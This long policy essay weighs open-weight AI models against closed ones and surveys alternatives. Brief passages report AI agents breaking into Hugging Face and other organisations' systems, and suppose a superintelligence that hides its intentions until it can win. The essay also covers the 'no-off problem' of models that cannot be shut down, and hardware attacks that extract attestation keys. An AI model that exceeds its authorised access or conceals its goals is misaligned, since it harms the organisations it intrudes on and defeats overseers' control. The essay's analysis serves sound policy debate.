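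In most cases they found too little evidence to establish the added risk, though they judged it low in a few, such as the automated search for software flaws. They were writing in February 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading open model, and expected the risk to change as models and defences improved. In October 2026, after a wave of critical vulnerabilities, Nathan Lambert, a defender of open models, asked whether he had misjudged the danger of automated searches for software flaws (Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). He did not fully concede that he had, because he thought the strain on security teams looked like "the system working".

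The method is still the right way to estimate harm, and Tse and colleagues use it. They would require the most intensive testing for an open model that surpasses the best closed ones, and only light checks for one well below them. But the method does not change the fact that release is irreversible, which matters again in the sixth step. If an analyst underestimates the added risk of a closed model, the provider can correct the mistake, but if the model is open, only better defences, the subject of the fifth step, can then limit the harm.

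### Does cutting off customers protect anyone?

Krikorian's point that a company can cut off only its own customers is one form of the marginal-risk reply. A ban achieves nothing if the banned user can download an equally good model.

Chinese laboratories were publishing capable open models when Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June, which seemed to support his argument. But even Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, which opposed the suspension order, acknowledged that those releases did not prove parity with Mythos and that the order could still gain some time.

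That concession shows when Krikorian's argument works. A ban deprives an attacker only of what the closed model can do that the best open one cannot. If the open model is just as good, the attacker loses nothing, and withholding another similar model does little. If it is worse, the ban limits the attacker, and publishing the better model would remove that limit. The argument therefore supports releasing models that match what people can already download, but not more capable ones, because the easy alternative would exist only as a result of releasing them.

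Even if every model with some dangerous ability were closed, a banned user could try another company. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated multi-stage cyberattack, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three. Someone banned from one could have switched to the other with little loss of capability, but the second provider could also have monitored their requests and closed their account.

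Providers can also report the accounts they close, as Anthropic did in the Claude case. Such a report can lead investigators to a person who has since switched to an open model, but there would have been no report if that person had used an open model from the start.

Closed models offer less protection if the provider cannot keep them closed. The signatories of the July letter, which Willison quotes, warn that attackers can breach closed models and that the models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. Stolen weights, like published ones, cannot be recalled, and the thief has no reason to test the model first.

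The larger difficulty is that the critics' policy has to bind every maker of comparable models. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) accepts that nobody can recall a downloaded model but opposes an American ban because he thinks it would let Chinese models with weaker safeguards dominate. He wants the US government to commit tens of billions of dollars to buying safer open models from American developers. That might make the models most people use safer, but an attacker would still choose the least restricted one available. Amodei's tests have the same limitation, and he says they would work only if they were global and China took part. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because it would be as exposed to them as anyone else.

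## The case for waiting until the first serious harm

Amodei's tests would have to be in place before a dangerous model came out. Alexander expects much the same trouble from open weights as the critics do, but in his August post on Astral Codex Ten he advises people who worry about AI to wait rather than campaign for early restrictions, because he thinks a frightening incident will probably bring a ban anyway.

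### The argument step by step

1. Campaigning for restrictions before anyone has suffered serious harm uses up political support, and it would probably fail.
2. After a visible harm, governments react strongly, perhaps too strongly.
3. Criminals who misuse open models will cause small harms before they cause large ones.
4. The reaction to a small harm will come in time to prevent the large ones.
5. People who worry about AI should therefore save early action for dangers that give no such warning.

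Alexander doesn't list the fourth claim separately, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, because a warning is useless if it comes too late for anyone to act on it.

He bases his view of politics on the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID and the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In his account, the public resents even small sacrifices before a disaster but demands large ones afterwards. He calls an early, smaller harm a "foreshock", after the tremors that can precede an earthquake. For hacking, he expects billions of dollars in damage and some lawsuits, followed by a panic that ends in a ban.

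He notes that the median number of deaths in the non-state biological attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An anthrax mailing that would have hurt one person would then hurt two, and he thinks two deaths in an AI-assisted attack would be enough for a ban. He would reserve early action for the danger of a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would have every reason to hide its intentions until it could win.

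Alexander concedes that accepting such losses "sounds callous". But he also has a more generous reason for waiting. He thinks supporters of open weights are right about independence, and that defenders might do so well that even the small disaster never happens. "This would shock me," he writes, but little would be lost by finding out and the benefits could be large, so he thinks supporters are owed the chance to try.

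That reason for waiting holds even if defenders will probably lose, as long as their losing would do limited harm. The experiment may be worth it if the first serious harm is a billion-dollar theft, but not if it is an epidemic, which would harm people who never agreed to the experiment.

While they wait, Alexander wants safety advocates to publish their honest prediction and to support good policies that happen to damage open weights, as long as the advocates admit the damage.

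### What early action costs

There is good evidence that politicians gain little from preventing disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about fifteen dollars of later damage. Preparation is harder to notice than a relief cheque because people don't know that a flood would otherwise have destroyed their house.

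Open weights also have organised supporters, including more than 270 signatories of the July letter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the first analysis he saw of the FRONTIER Act, a bill to regulate the largest AI developers. Its author concluded that the bill would not kill open-source AI but still called it awful, because a regulator could later move the thresholds. People who oppose a bill for what it might become would oppose an outright ban much more strongly.

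But early action can take forms other than a ban. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), described how a crisis opens a short "policy window" in which politicians adopt proposals that specialists have already worked out. For example, Congress had argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

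Advocates who follow Alexander's advice therefore still need to prepare before the first serious harm. Someone must decide which models a restriction would cover and who would test them, and drafting those rules uses up far less support than trying to pass them. If nobody drafts them, a frightened government will use whatever proposal is available. This preparation is consistent with Alexander's argument, though he doesn't ask for it.

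### How governments react

Research on disasters only partly supports his view of governments. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that these events draw attention much more reliably than they change policy. Policy change depends a lot on whether an organised group is ready to use the event.

The best example in support of Alexander's view is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Within a year, Congress passed a law requiring laboratories to register their stocks of dangerous pathogens. COVID is a weaker example. It killed more than a million Americans, yet Congress never passed the $65 billion plan for future pandemics that the White House proposed in 2021.

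Guns may be the closest comparison, since millions of law-abiding people already own them and an organised movement defends that ownership. A gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, and a bill to extend background checks on buyers failed in the Senate four months later.

In 2026 the American government reacted to AI incidents several times, and it mostly left open models alone.

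The first measure was an executive order that President Trump signed in June. It set up a voluntary programme under which the government can examine a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). By August, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. On 4 August officials told the leading companies how the programme would work. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that the programme would exempt Chinese open-weight models, and calls the exemption a setback for Amodei. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that American open-weight models are exempt too.

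Xinhua also reports that an exempt model could still face review later if its abilities jumped, so the White House can still react. When officials described the programme, it was still voluntary and they had no plans to publish its rules. By early December, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law to back it.

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and developers who defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports the worry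 that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident", the kind of reaction Alexander predicts.

Yet the bill would not cover open weights, because it applies only to systems that a company hosts, as thezvi points out. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that training must have cost more than $100 million in computing and that the operator must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the break-in that inspired it. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu hoped to pass it before the Congress ended in early January.

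The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, is broader. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and risk-management plans among the act's requirements, which depend on the developer's size. The act covers only developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

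That threshold could miss capable open models. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per active weight for each token of text. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, has 32 billion active weights and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its training took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Newer models need more, but a laboratory that trains efficiently or learns from a rival's outputs can get close to the frontier with less computation than the leaders used.

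The FRONTIER Act has not passed either. Its original text would have stopped states from imposing their own new obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would promote American open models and require regular public warnings about those from foreign adversaries, according to *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a commentary in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times that accuses Washington of double standards. Congress advanced the bill on 1 September, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) likewise presents it as part of the competition with China. As of early December, there were no reports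 that it had become law.

None of these measures would stop anyone from publishing weights, which suggests that general alarm about AI will not automatically lead to a ban on open weights. Governments tend to act where they have leverage, as the Commerce Department had over Anthropic in June, but no letter could have taken Kimi K3 offline. The lack of a ban in these measures doesn't refute Alexander, because the incidents that prompted them came from closed models.

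Attack campaigns in the autumn did not produce a ban either. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) found that on 2 December states were still moving ahead without a comprehensive federal law. That may change with the new Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. It also reports that the form of any legislation is unclear, and voters angry about data centres may have no opinion on open weights.

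### Would a small harm come first?

Alexander raises the best objection to his own claim about warnings. Biological attacks are rare and AI improves quickly, so there might be no attempted attack between the model that makes attacks twice as effective and the one that makes them a thousand times as effective.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose people attempt such attacks at random, $r$ times a year on average, and that $w$ years separate slight uplift from extreme uplift. The Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare independent events, gives the chance of no attempt in that period:

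$$P(\text{no warning}) = e^{-rw}$$

The inputs below are illustrative, since nobody knows either number.

| Attempts a year ($r$) | Years between slight and extreme uplift ($w$) | Chance of no warning attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 | 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 1 | 14% |

Even in the most favourable row, there is about a one in seven chance that the first AI-assisted attack is an extreme one, a risk few people would accept for an epidemic.

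Alexander replies that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. If the rate rose steadily over a year from one attempt a year to three, it would average two, and the chance of no warning would fall from 37 to 14 percent. This helps his case only if the extra attackers appear early, while the models are still only slightly useful.

Other corrections weaken the case for waiting. An attempt counts as a warning only if investigators discover that an AI helped and the government then has time to act. Suppose there are two attempts a year and one year between slight and extreme uplift. If investigators trace only half the attempts to an AI, the chance of no usable warning rises from 14 to 37 percent. If the government also needs six months to respond, only attempts in the first half of the year help, and the chance rises to 61 percent.

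Uncertainty about the rate of attempts also makes a year without one more likely, because the true rate may be much lower than the best guess. If the rate follows an exponential distribution with an average of two a year, the chance of no attempt in a year is $1/(1+2)$, or 33 percent, compared with 14 percent if the rate is known to be exactly two.

In his anthrax example, Alexander also assumes that slight uplift means slightly more deaths, but it might instead mean a slightly better chance of success. If one attempt in a hundred worked before and two in a hundred work now, most attackers will still fail, often without anyone hearing about them, but one who succeeds could kill many people. The median of zero deaths is a poor measure of that risk because it doesn't depend on how bad the worst cases are.

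Hacking is different because there are thousands of attacks a year, so it is practically certain that some will occur in the interval and that the small harms will come first. They will be hard to recognise, though, because hundreds of people get hacked every day, as Alexander himself says, and a gradual rise looks like an ordinary bad year. In late October thezvi wrote that computer security had probably just had its worst day in history, yet most people probably never heard about it. A leak had exposed a critical flaw in PHP, the language behind much of the web, a day before the fix was ready.

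This matters for biology too, because Alexander's last answer to his own objection is that hacking alone will get people's attention. If he is right, thefts and break-ins would prompt a ban before any biological attack, and the Poisson calculation would matter much less. But if people get used to more hacking, his argument depends on biological attackers giving the warning, which they may not do.

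### What a late ban could still achieve

A government that waited for the first serious harm would then have to restrict model weights that people already had. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once a developer has published the weights, export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. There is no such chokepoint for a copy on a private disk.

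A ban could still make open models less convenient by forcing American websites to remove the files and American cloud companies to stop serving the models. This would hinder casual criminals, because the largest models need expensive hardware. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes, more than twelve Nvidia H100 chips can hold. But an organised gang could rent that hardware abroad or use a smaller model, so hospitals and businesses that obey the law would lose the most.

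More businesses build on open-weight models every month, which makes a ban harder the longer a government waits. Global Times, citing Xinhua, reports that open-weight models accounted for 54 percent of the tokens passing through Vercel's AI Gateway, a service for developers, on 25 August. Some American policy proposals would increase that reliance. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests exempting AI companies from antitrust law so they can cooperate on security. In exchange, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after the models had passed independent risk evaluations. The evaluations might make releases safer, but every business that built on the models would be another opponent of a later ban.

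A late ban would therefore be useful mainly for stopping the next model. Existing copies do not get better unless their owners improve them. They become less useful for hacking as companies fix the flaws these models can find, although their advice on making a pathogen would stay just as useful. So if existing models can do only moderate damage when the ban takes effect, blocking further releases could be enough.

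An American ban would not keep the best open models from criminals, because those models are Chinese. Hedlin lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the leaders. Meta has since published a version of Muse Spark that it calls the most capable American open-weight model. According to thezvi, it scores 39 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 46 for the best Chinese open models. If the United States had forbidden its release, a criminal could still have downloaded a better Chinese model.

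Washington has some influence over future Chinese models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, finds that by mid-October the government had not put their makers on the Entity List over distillation, which would have restricted American exports to them. Instead, it relied on procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors. In November, the Commerce Department extended its chip controls to foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) describes the rule as the latest step to limit China's use of American chips to train its best models.

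The limit is fairly low. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips bound for a data centre need a licence if the data centre gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40 percent of peak speed, these could train a model like Kimi K2 in about four months, but a run of $10^{26}$ operations would take them more than ten years. Chinese laboratories also have chips at home, which this rule does not cover.

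Closed-model companies can also make distillation harder. Dean Ball of OpenAI used to think distillation explained about 30 percent of how closely Chinese models follow American ones, and now says about half. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but if he is right, better defences against distillation would slow future open models without a ban. No major Chinese laboratory released an open model between 21 September and 16 October, and thezvi lists better defences as a possible reason. Nathan Lambert suggested a shortage of computing power and more safety talks between Chinese laboratories and their government. DeepSeek released an open model on 17 October, and a gap of under four weeks could easily be chance.

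The Chinese government could stop Chinese laboratories from publishing weights far more effectively than the US government could. A late ban would therefore probably need an agreement between the two governments to work, and negotiating it would use up some of the time between the first serious attack and the arrival of extreme uplift. If an agreement took a year and extreme uplift came a year after slight uplift, even an attack on the first day of slight uplift would come too late to be a useful warning.

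## Ways to keep people independent without open weights

If governments banned open weights, or laboratories stopped publishing them, people would need some other protection against the companies they depend on. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that there are other ways to become a yeoman, but he didn't list any. Lawyers, companies and researchers have proposed at least six, mostly without open weights in mind. Several already operate on a small scale.

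### Duties on providers

When the economy came to depend on railways and telephones, American governments mostly left the companies in private hands but took away their freedom to choose customers and terms. Law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) propose the same for AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They describe an industry with four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. New applications appear constantly, but they run on layers that a few companies control. In cloud computing, those companies are Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

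One tool they recommend is structural separation, which bars a company from combining businesses when it could use one to favour the other. The Hepburn Act of 1906 stopped American railroads from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, because a railroad with its own coal mine could give rival mines worse service. A similar rule for AI would stop a cloud company from also selling models.

A milder rule would let the company keep both businesses but require it to serve everyone on equal terms, at published prices that a regulator might cap. Interoperability rules would make it easier for customers to leave. American telephone companies, for example, have to let customers take their numbers to a rival. A common API would similarly let developers switch models without rewriting their software.

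Narechania and Sitaraman consider separation easier to enforce than equal treatment, because a regulator can easily see whether a company owns a forbidden business. To enforce equal treatment, the regulator has to examine prices and contracts, or wait for complaints from customers who may fear their supplier.

They expect less from antitrust law. Antitrust agencies act after the harm and against one company at a time, which can take years. The companies best placed to sue often depend on the company they would be suing. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court was also sceptical of forcing dominant companies to share facilities with rivals. Antitrust law can still block a merger, but it is too slow to help a hospital that suddenly loses its AI.

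Lawmakers could require a model provider to explain a cut-off, keep the service running during a dispute and accept an outsider's decision. Equal treatment wouldn't protect customers from a provider that cut everyone off or applied the same bad rule to all of them. Other industries have faced similar duties. In *Memphis Light, Gas and Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a city utility must tell customers how to dispute a bill before cutting off their power. A 2019 EU regulation required online marketplaces to give business sellers reasons and 30 days' notice before closing their accounts.

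How much a notice rule protected customers would depend on its exceptions. A provider should not have to spend 30 days hearing an appeal from a customer who seems to be making a pathogen. The EU regulation also waived the notice period when the law required a marketplace to act at once. With that exception, a notice rule would not have helped Anthropic's customers in June 2026, because the company was obeying a government order.

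The law can also require providers to make data portable. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers move to a rival. A similar rule for AI could cover stored conversations and the memory an assistant builds about its user. But the model's behaviour would not move with the data. A business that spent a year refining its instructions for one model might find that another responds to them differently, and any version it had fine-tuned through the provider's service would stay on the provider's machines.

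For now, model providers in the United States and the EU can generally close an account under terms they wrote themselves.

### Publicly run models

A government could also offer its own AI service at a set price, in competition with private companies. Narechania and Sitaraman call this a public option. It limits what private companies can charge, even to people who never use the public service, while private competition pushes the public service to be good. They discuss the idea mainly for cloud computing, where Japan was building a public supercomputer for AI companies to use. An American plan for a National AI Research Resource didn't make clear whether the government would run the machines or buy services from private companies.

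California's AI safety bill SB 1047 included a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for startups, researchers and community groups. According to Tech Policy Press, OpenAI lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, which he did in 2024. A narrower law in 2025 set up a group to plan CalCompute but left the funding to a later budget.

Switzerland has gone further and built its own model. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion weights, along with the training data and code. Anyone can download Apertus, but a public body could instead keep its model's weights on its own machines and offer the model over the internet. That would be the relevant option if open weights became illegal or too dangerous.

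The main practical difficulty is keeping up with the frontier. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* lists several European efforts, including 19 "AI Factories" built around public supercomputers, but estimates that the EU hosts only 5 or 6 percent of the world's AI computing power, against about 75 percent in the United States. The Centre wants European governments to use their purchasing budgets, about 2 trillion euros a year, to support European developers of open-weight models, but would not require governments to buy open models where closed ones are clearly better. That exception is sensible, but it means Europe would still depend on large AI companies for some tasks.

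A public model also makes the state the supplier. Officials could read what people asked about their taxes, their health or the government, and they could withdraw the service. Some countries have charters that limit ministers' control over public broadcasters. A public AI service could have a similar charter, but it would protect users only as long as the government respected it.

### Closed models on sealed machines

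A provider can keep a model's weights and still be unable to read what customers send to it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, launched in 2024, works this way for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone to handle itself. In outline:

1. Apple publishes the software that runs on its servers and records a fingerprint of each version in a public log. Nobody can secretly alter past entries.
2. When a server starts, a security chip inside it takes a fingerprint of the software that is actually running and signs it.
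3. The phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in the log. If it finds no match, it does not send the request.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that pass this check can read it. The request travels through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's network address from Apple.
5. The server answers and deletes the request. Its software has no tool that would let Apple's staff log in and look.

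Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would build on Google's Gemini but still run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute. A company can therefore offer a model built on another company's closed model without either company reading the requests.

Users can check the software but not the chips, so they still have to trust whoever made the hardware. TEE.fail, a paper from October 2025, showed that a device costing under $1,000, placed between the processor and memory of servers with Intel and AMD security features, could be used to extract the keys that prove a machine is running approved software. The attack did not involve Apple's chips. It requires physical access to the server, which the company that owns a data centre always has.

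Sealed machines do little to stop a provider from cutting customers off. The provider can still close an account, raise the price or shut down the whole service. But it can't punish customers for what they ask, because it never sees their questions.

Misuse is the greater difficulty. A filter inside the sealed machine can refuse a dangerous request, but investigators cannot read the conversation later. A fully sealed service would have nothing like the 30-day record Anthropic kept of Fable use. As a compromise, the machine could release only the conversations its filter flags, under rules users can inspect. That would allow some investigation, but people whose harmless requests set off the filter would lose their privacy, and attackers could study the published software to find ways around the filter.

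### Models that no participant holds whole

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) proposes that people train and run a model together without any of them being able to take away a complete copy. Participants connect their computers over the internet, and each works on a piece of the model. They earn credentials in proportion to the computing they contribute. Anyone who wants to run the finished model needs credentials, which holders can sell. Alexander Long works at Pluralis Research, a company that develops the method.

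He thinks payment is essential because volunteers cannot supply enough computing. The largest volunteer network, Folding@home, peaked at 1.2 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is $10^{18}$ operations a second) in March 2020, while the 350,000 H100 chips that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 could reach roughly 350 exaFLOPS. Bitcoin miners, who are paid, used about 17 gigawatts of power on average in 2022, compared with the 0.24 gigawatts Meta's chips would use. People will therefore pool enormous resources for profit, but they may not own the right machines, since Bitcoin mining hardware cannot train a model.

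The credentials keep their value only if the weights stay divided. If someone could assemble a complete copy, they could run it more cheaply in a single data centre, and nobody would need to pay the participants. Under Long's standard, extracting a usable model must take more computing than training one from scratch.

Pluralis later described a way to approach this in *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2025). Suppose two neighbouring participants hold matrices $A$ and $B$, so that together they turn an input $x$ into $BAx$. The system picks a random invertible matrix $R$ and replaces $A$ with $RA$ and $B$ with $BR^{-1}$. The output stays the same:

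$$(BR^{-1})(RA)x = BAx$$

But a thief who copied $A$ before the change and $BR^{-1}$ after it gets $BR^{-1}Ax$, which is useless. With frequent changes, a thief cannot collect the pieces one at a time. People who held every piece at the same time could still put the model together, so the protection depends on many participants who do not all collude.

Training at this scale is also hard. Long puts ordinary internet connections at about 100 megabytes a second and links inside a data centre at 200 gigabytes a second, 2,000 times faster. He wanted a system that could cope with slow connections, models too large for any one machine, participants who come and go, saboteurs, and computers of very different power, but no system could handle all five when he wrote. In late 2025 Pluralis opened a training run to the public for a model with 7.5 billion weights, about a tenth the size of the larger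 Apertus.

Participants might also fake their work to collect the reward. The system could require a deposit, recheck some of the work at random and destroy the deposit of anyone it catches. If faking a step saves a cost $c$, the system checks a fraction $q$ of the steps and the deposit is $D$, cheating loses money on average when

$$qD > c$$

If the system checks one step in a hundred, the deposit must be worth more than a hundred times the cost of a step. A deposit that large protects the model, but it shuts out people who have a computer and no spare money.

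Long worries most about the "no-off problem". The operator of a closed model can shut it down, but a jointly held model keeps running as long as enough participants stay online to hold all its pieces. To stop it, nearly all of them would have to leave at about the same time, and if the model were valuable, they would earn money by staying. During training, outsiders could sabotage the model by joining and contributing bad work, though they would lose their deposits. Such sabotage becomes less effective as the system gets better at detecting false work.

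Long still believes this approach would reduce the overall risk. The training data and design would be public, which makes hidden flaws easier to find, and no participant acting alone could strip out the safeguards, as anyone can with a downloaded model. These advantages over open weights depend on participants governing the model well, and Long accepts that those with more computing power would have more influence. Large data centres could also join, so the biggest AI companies might end up owning most of the model.

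### A share of the proceeds or the computing power

If AI takes over most work, people will need an income as well as access to a model. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues that wealth will then go mostly to those who "own the robots", and that more people should therefore own part of the AI economy.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a voluntary version, in which AI companies would sign a binding promise to give away part of any extreme profits, for example those above 1 percent of world output. Signing early costs little because each company thinks such profits are unlikely. World output is around $110 trillion a year, so that threshold would be about $1.1 trillion in annual profit. At an invented rate of 20 percent on profits above the threshold, a company that made $2.1 trillion in profit would pay $200 billion,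 or about $25 for each person on Earth.

OpenAI once made a similar commitment. In 2019 it capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors, and promised any excess to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it reorganised in October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and the non-profit received ordinary shares. A windfall clause would therefore have to be very hard to renegotiate.

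OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. It calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". According to The Decoder, it also treats access to AI as fundamental to taking part in the economy, like literacy or electricity.

Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* that Altman first suggested a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025. By July 2026 the two sides were discussing 5 percent of OpenAI. Ziady (2026) values that stake at about $42.6 billion in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, which comes to roughly $125 for each American. Other leading AI companies would contribute the same share to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth.

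Hill and Menke estimate in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that a 5 percent stake in six large companies would be worth about $800 billion. They consider that far too little, partly because the government would gradually spend it, and they prefer a permanent fund like Norway's. At an illustrative payout rate of 4 percent, a permanent fund of $800 billion would give each American about $94 a year. That would not replace a wage, though the payment would grow if AI companies became much more valuable.

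Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger share. On 2 June he announced a bill that would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on AI companies, payable in shares (Fortune, 2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) says the money would go towards dividends, housing and other public needs. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) explains that the government would also gain voting rights and seats on company boards. It could then influence how the companies treat their users, which it could not do through dividends alone. The Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional.

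Trump favours voluntary deals. When TIME asked him whether the government would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. As of July, Anthropic had not discussed the idea with the administration. Even if the new Congress passed Sanders's bill, Trump could veto it.

A public fund makes people depend on politicians instead of companies. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year, ruling that residents have no automatic right to the money.

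Owning shares also gives a government a reason to favour the companies it is supposed to regulate. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give Washington an incentive to help the company grow. The Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* counts 41 companies in which the administration has taken or announced a stake. It quotes a similar worry about defence, that if the Pentagon owns part of one supplier and a competitor offers a better price, it is unclear who should get the contract. A government with shares in closed AI laboratories would lose money whenever customers moved to open models, and would also decide whether those models were legal.

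thezvi thought OpenAI's 5 percent offer looked like "tribute" because the company was discussing it while waiting for permission to release GPT-5.6 widely. If so, the offer would have secured independence for OpenAI but not for its users.

In a 2024 interview, Altman also suggested "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a share of a future model's capacity to use, sell or give away. People could do more with this than with a small dividend, but OpenAI could still set the rules if the share worked only on its machines. Holders would be more independent if they could use their share in any data centre and on any model.

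### Access for vetted users

Some people need a model to do things that would be unsafe to offer to the public. A security team may need it to write attacks to test the team's own defences, and a scientist may need answers that a filter would block. Providers can give these users special access without releasing the weights.

The Centre for Future Generations uses dbGaP, an American database of genetic and health information, as one of its templates. A researcher who wants data from it describes the project, an official at the researcher's institution vouches for the application, and a government committee decides whether to approve it. In AI, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted defenders access to a Mythos model.

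Vetted access can benefit people who never qualify for it, because defenders fix software that everyone uses and researchers find flaws that affect everyone. But it makes few people independent. Large companies with compliance departments will find it easier to qualify than village clinics will, and those who qualify can lose their access. Vetting can also fail if an applicant lies or a criminal steals an approved user's password.

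A company that vets researchers itself might reject those who criticise it. The EU's Digital Services Act avoids this for research on social media by letting national regulators decide which researchers qualify. The largest platforms then have to give those researchers data. A similar rule for AI would take the decision away from the provider, but it would give the regulator more power.

### How the options compare

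The table scores each option on five tests, and "yes" is always the better result for the user or the public. The scores apply if the public model is closed and vetted users access a model on its maker's machines.

| Option | Safe from cut-off | Private | User can alter the model | User shares the income | Dangerous use can be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
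| Duties on providers | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Public model | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Sealed machines | No | Mostly | No | No | Partly |
| Jointly held model | Mostly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Share of proceeds | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vetted access | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |

Only open weights fully protect users from a cut-off, because a saved copy keeps working. A jointly held model comes close, but it needs enough participants to stay online, and they could agree to exclude someone. Laws can require a private provider or a public service to give notice and hear an appeal before cutting someone off, but a government can override or repeal those laws. Sealed machines, a dividend and vetted access leave the provider free to withdraw the service.

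People who run open weights on their own computers keep their requests private. Sealed machines offer almost as much privacy, but users have to trust the hardware. The operator can still read requests under equal-access duties or with a public model, even if the law limits what it may do with them. When a model is jointly held, the participants who process its first layers can often reconstruct the text. A dividend doesn't affect privacy. Providers have good reason to watch vetted users more closely than others, because those users get access to more dangerous capabilities.

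Anyone with the weights can alter a model freely. An equal-access rule could let every customer fine-tune a closed model through the provider's service, and a public operator could offer the same, but the provider and the operator would each limit what users could change. The participants in a jointly held model would have to agree on changes. Vetted users may get a version with fewer refusals, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos 5, but they cannot change it freely. Sealed machines and dividends do not let users alter the model.

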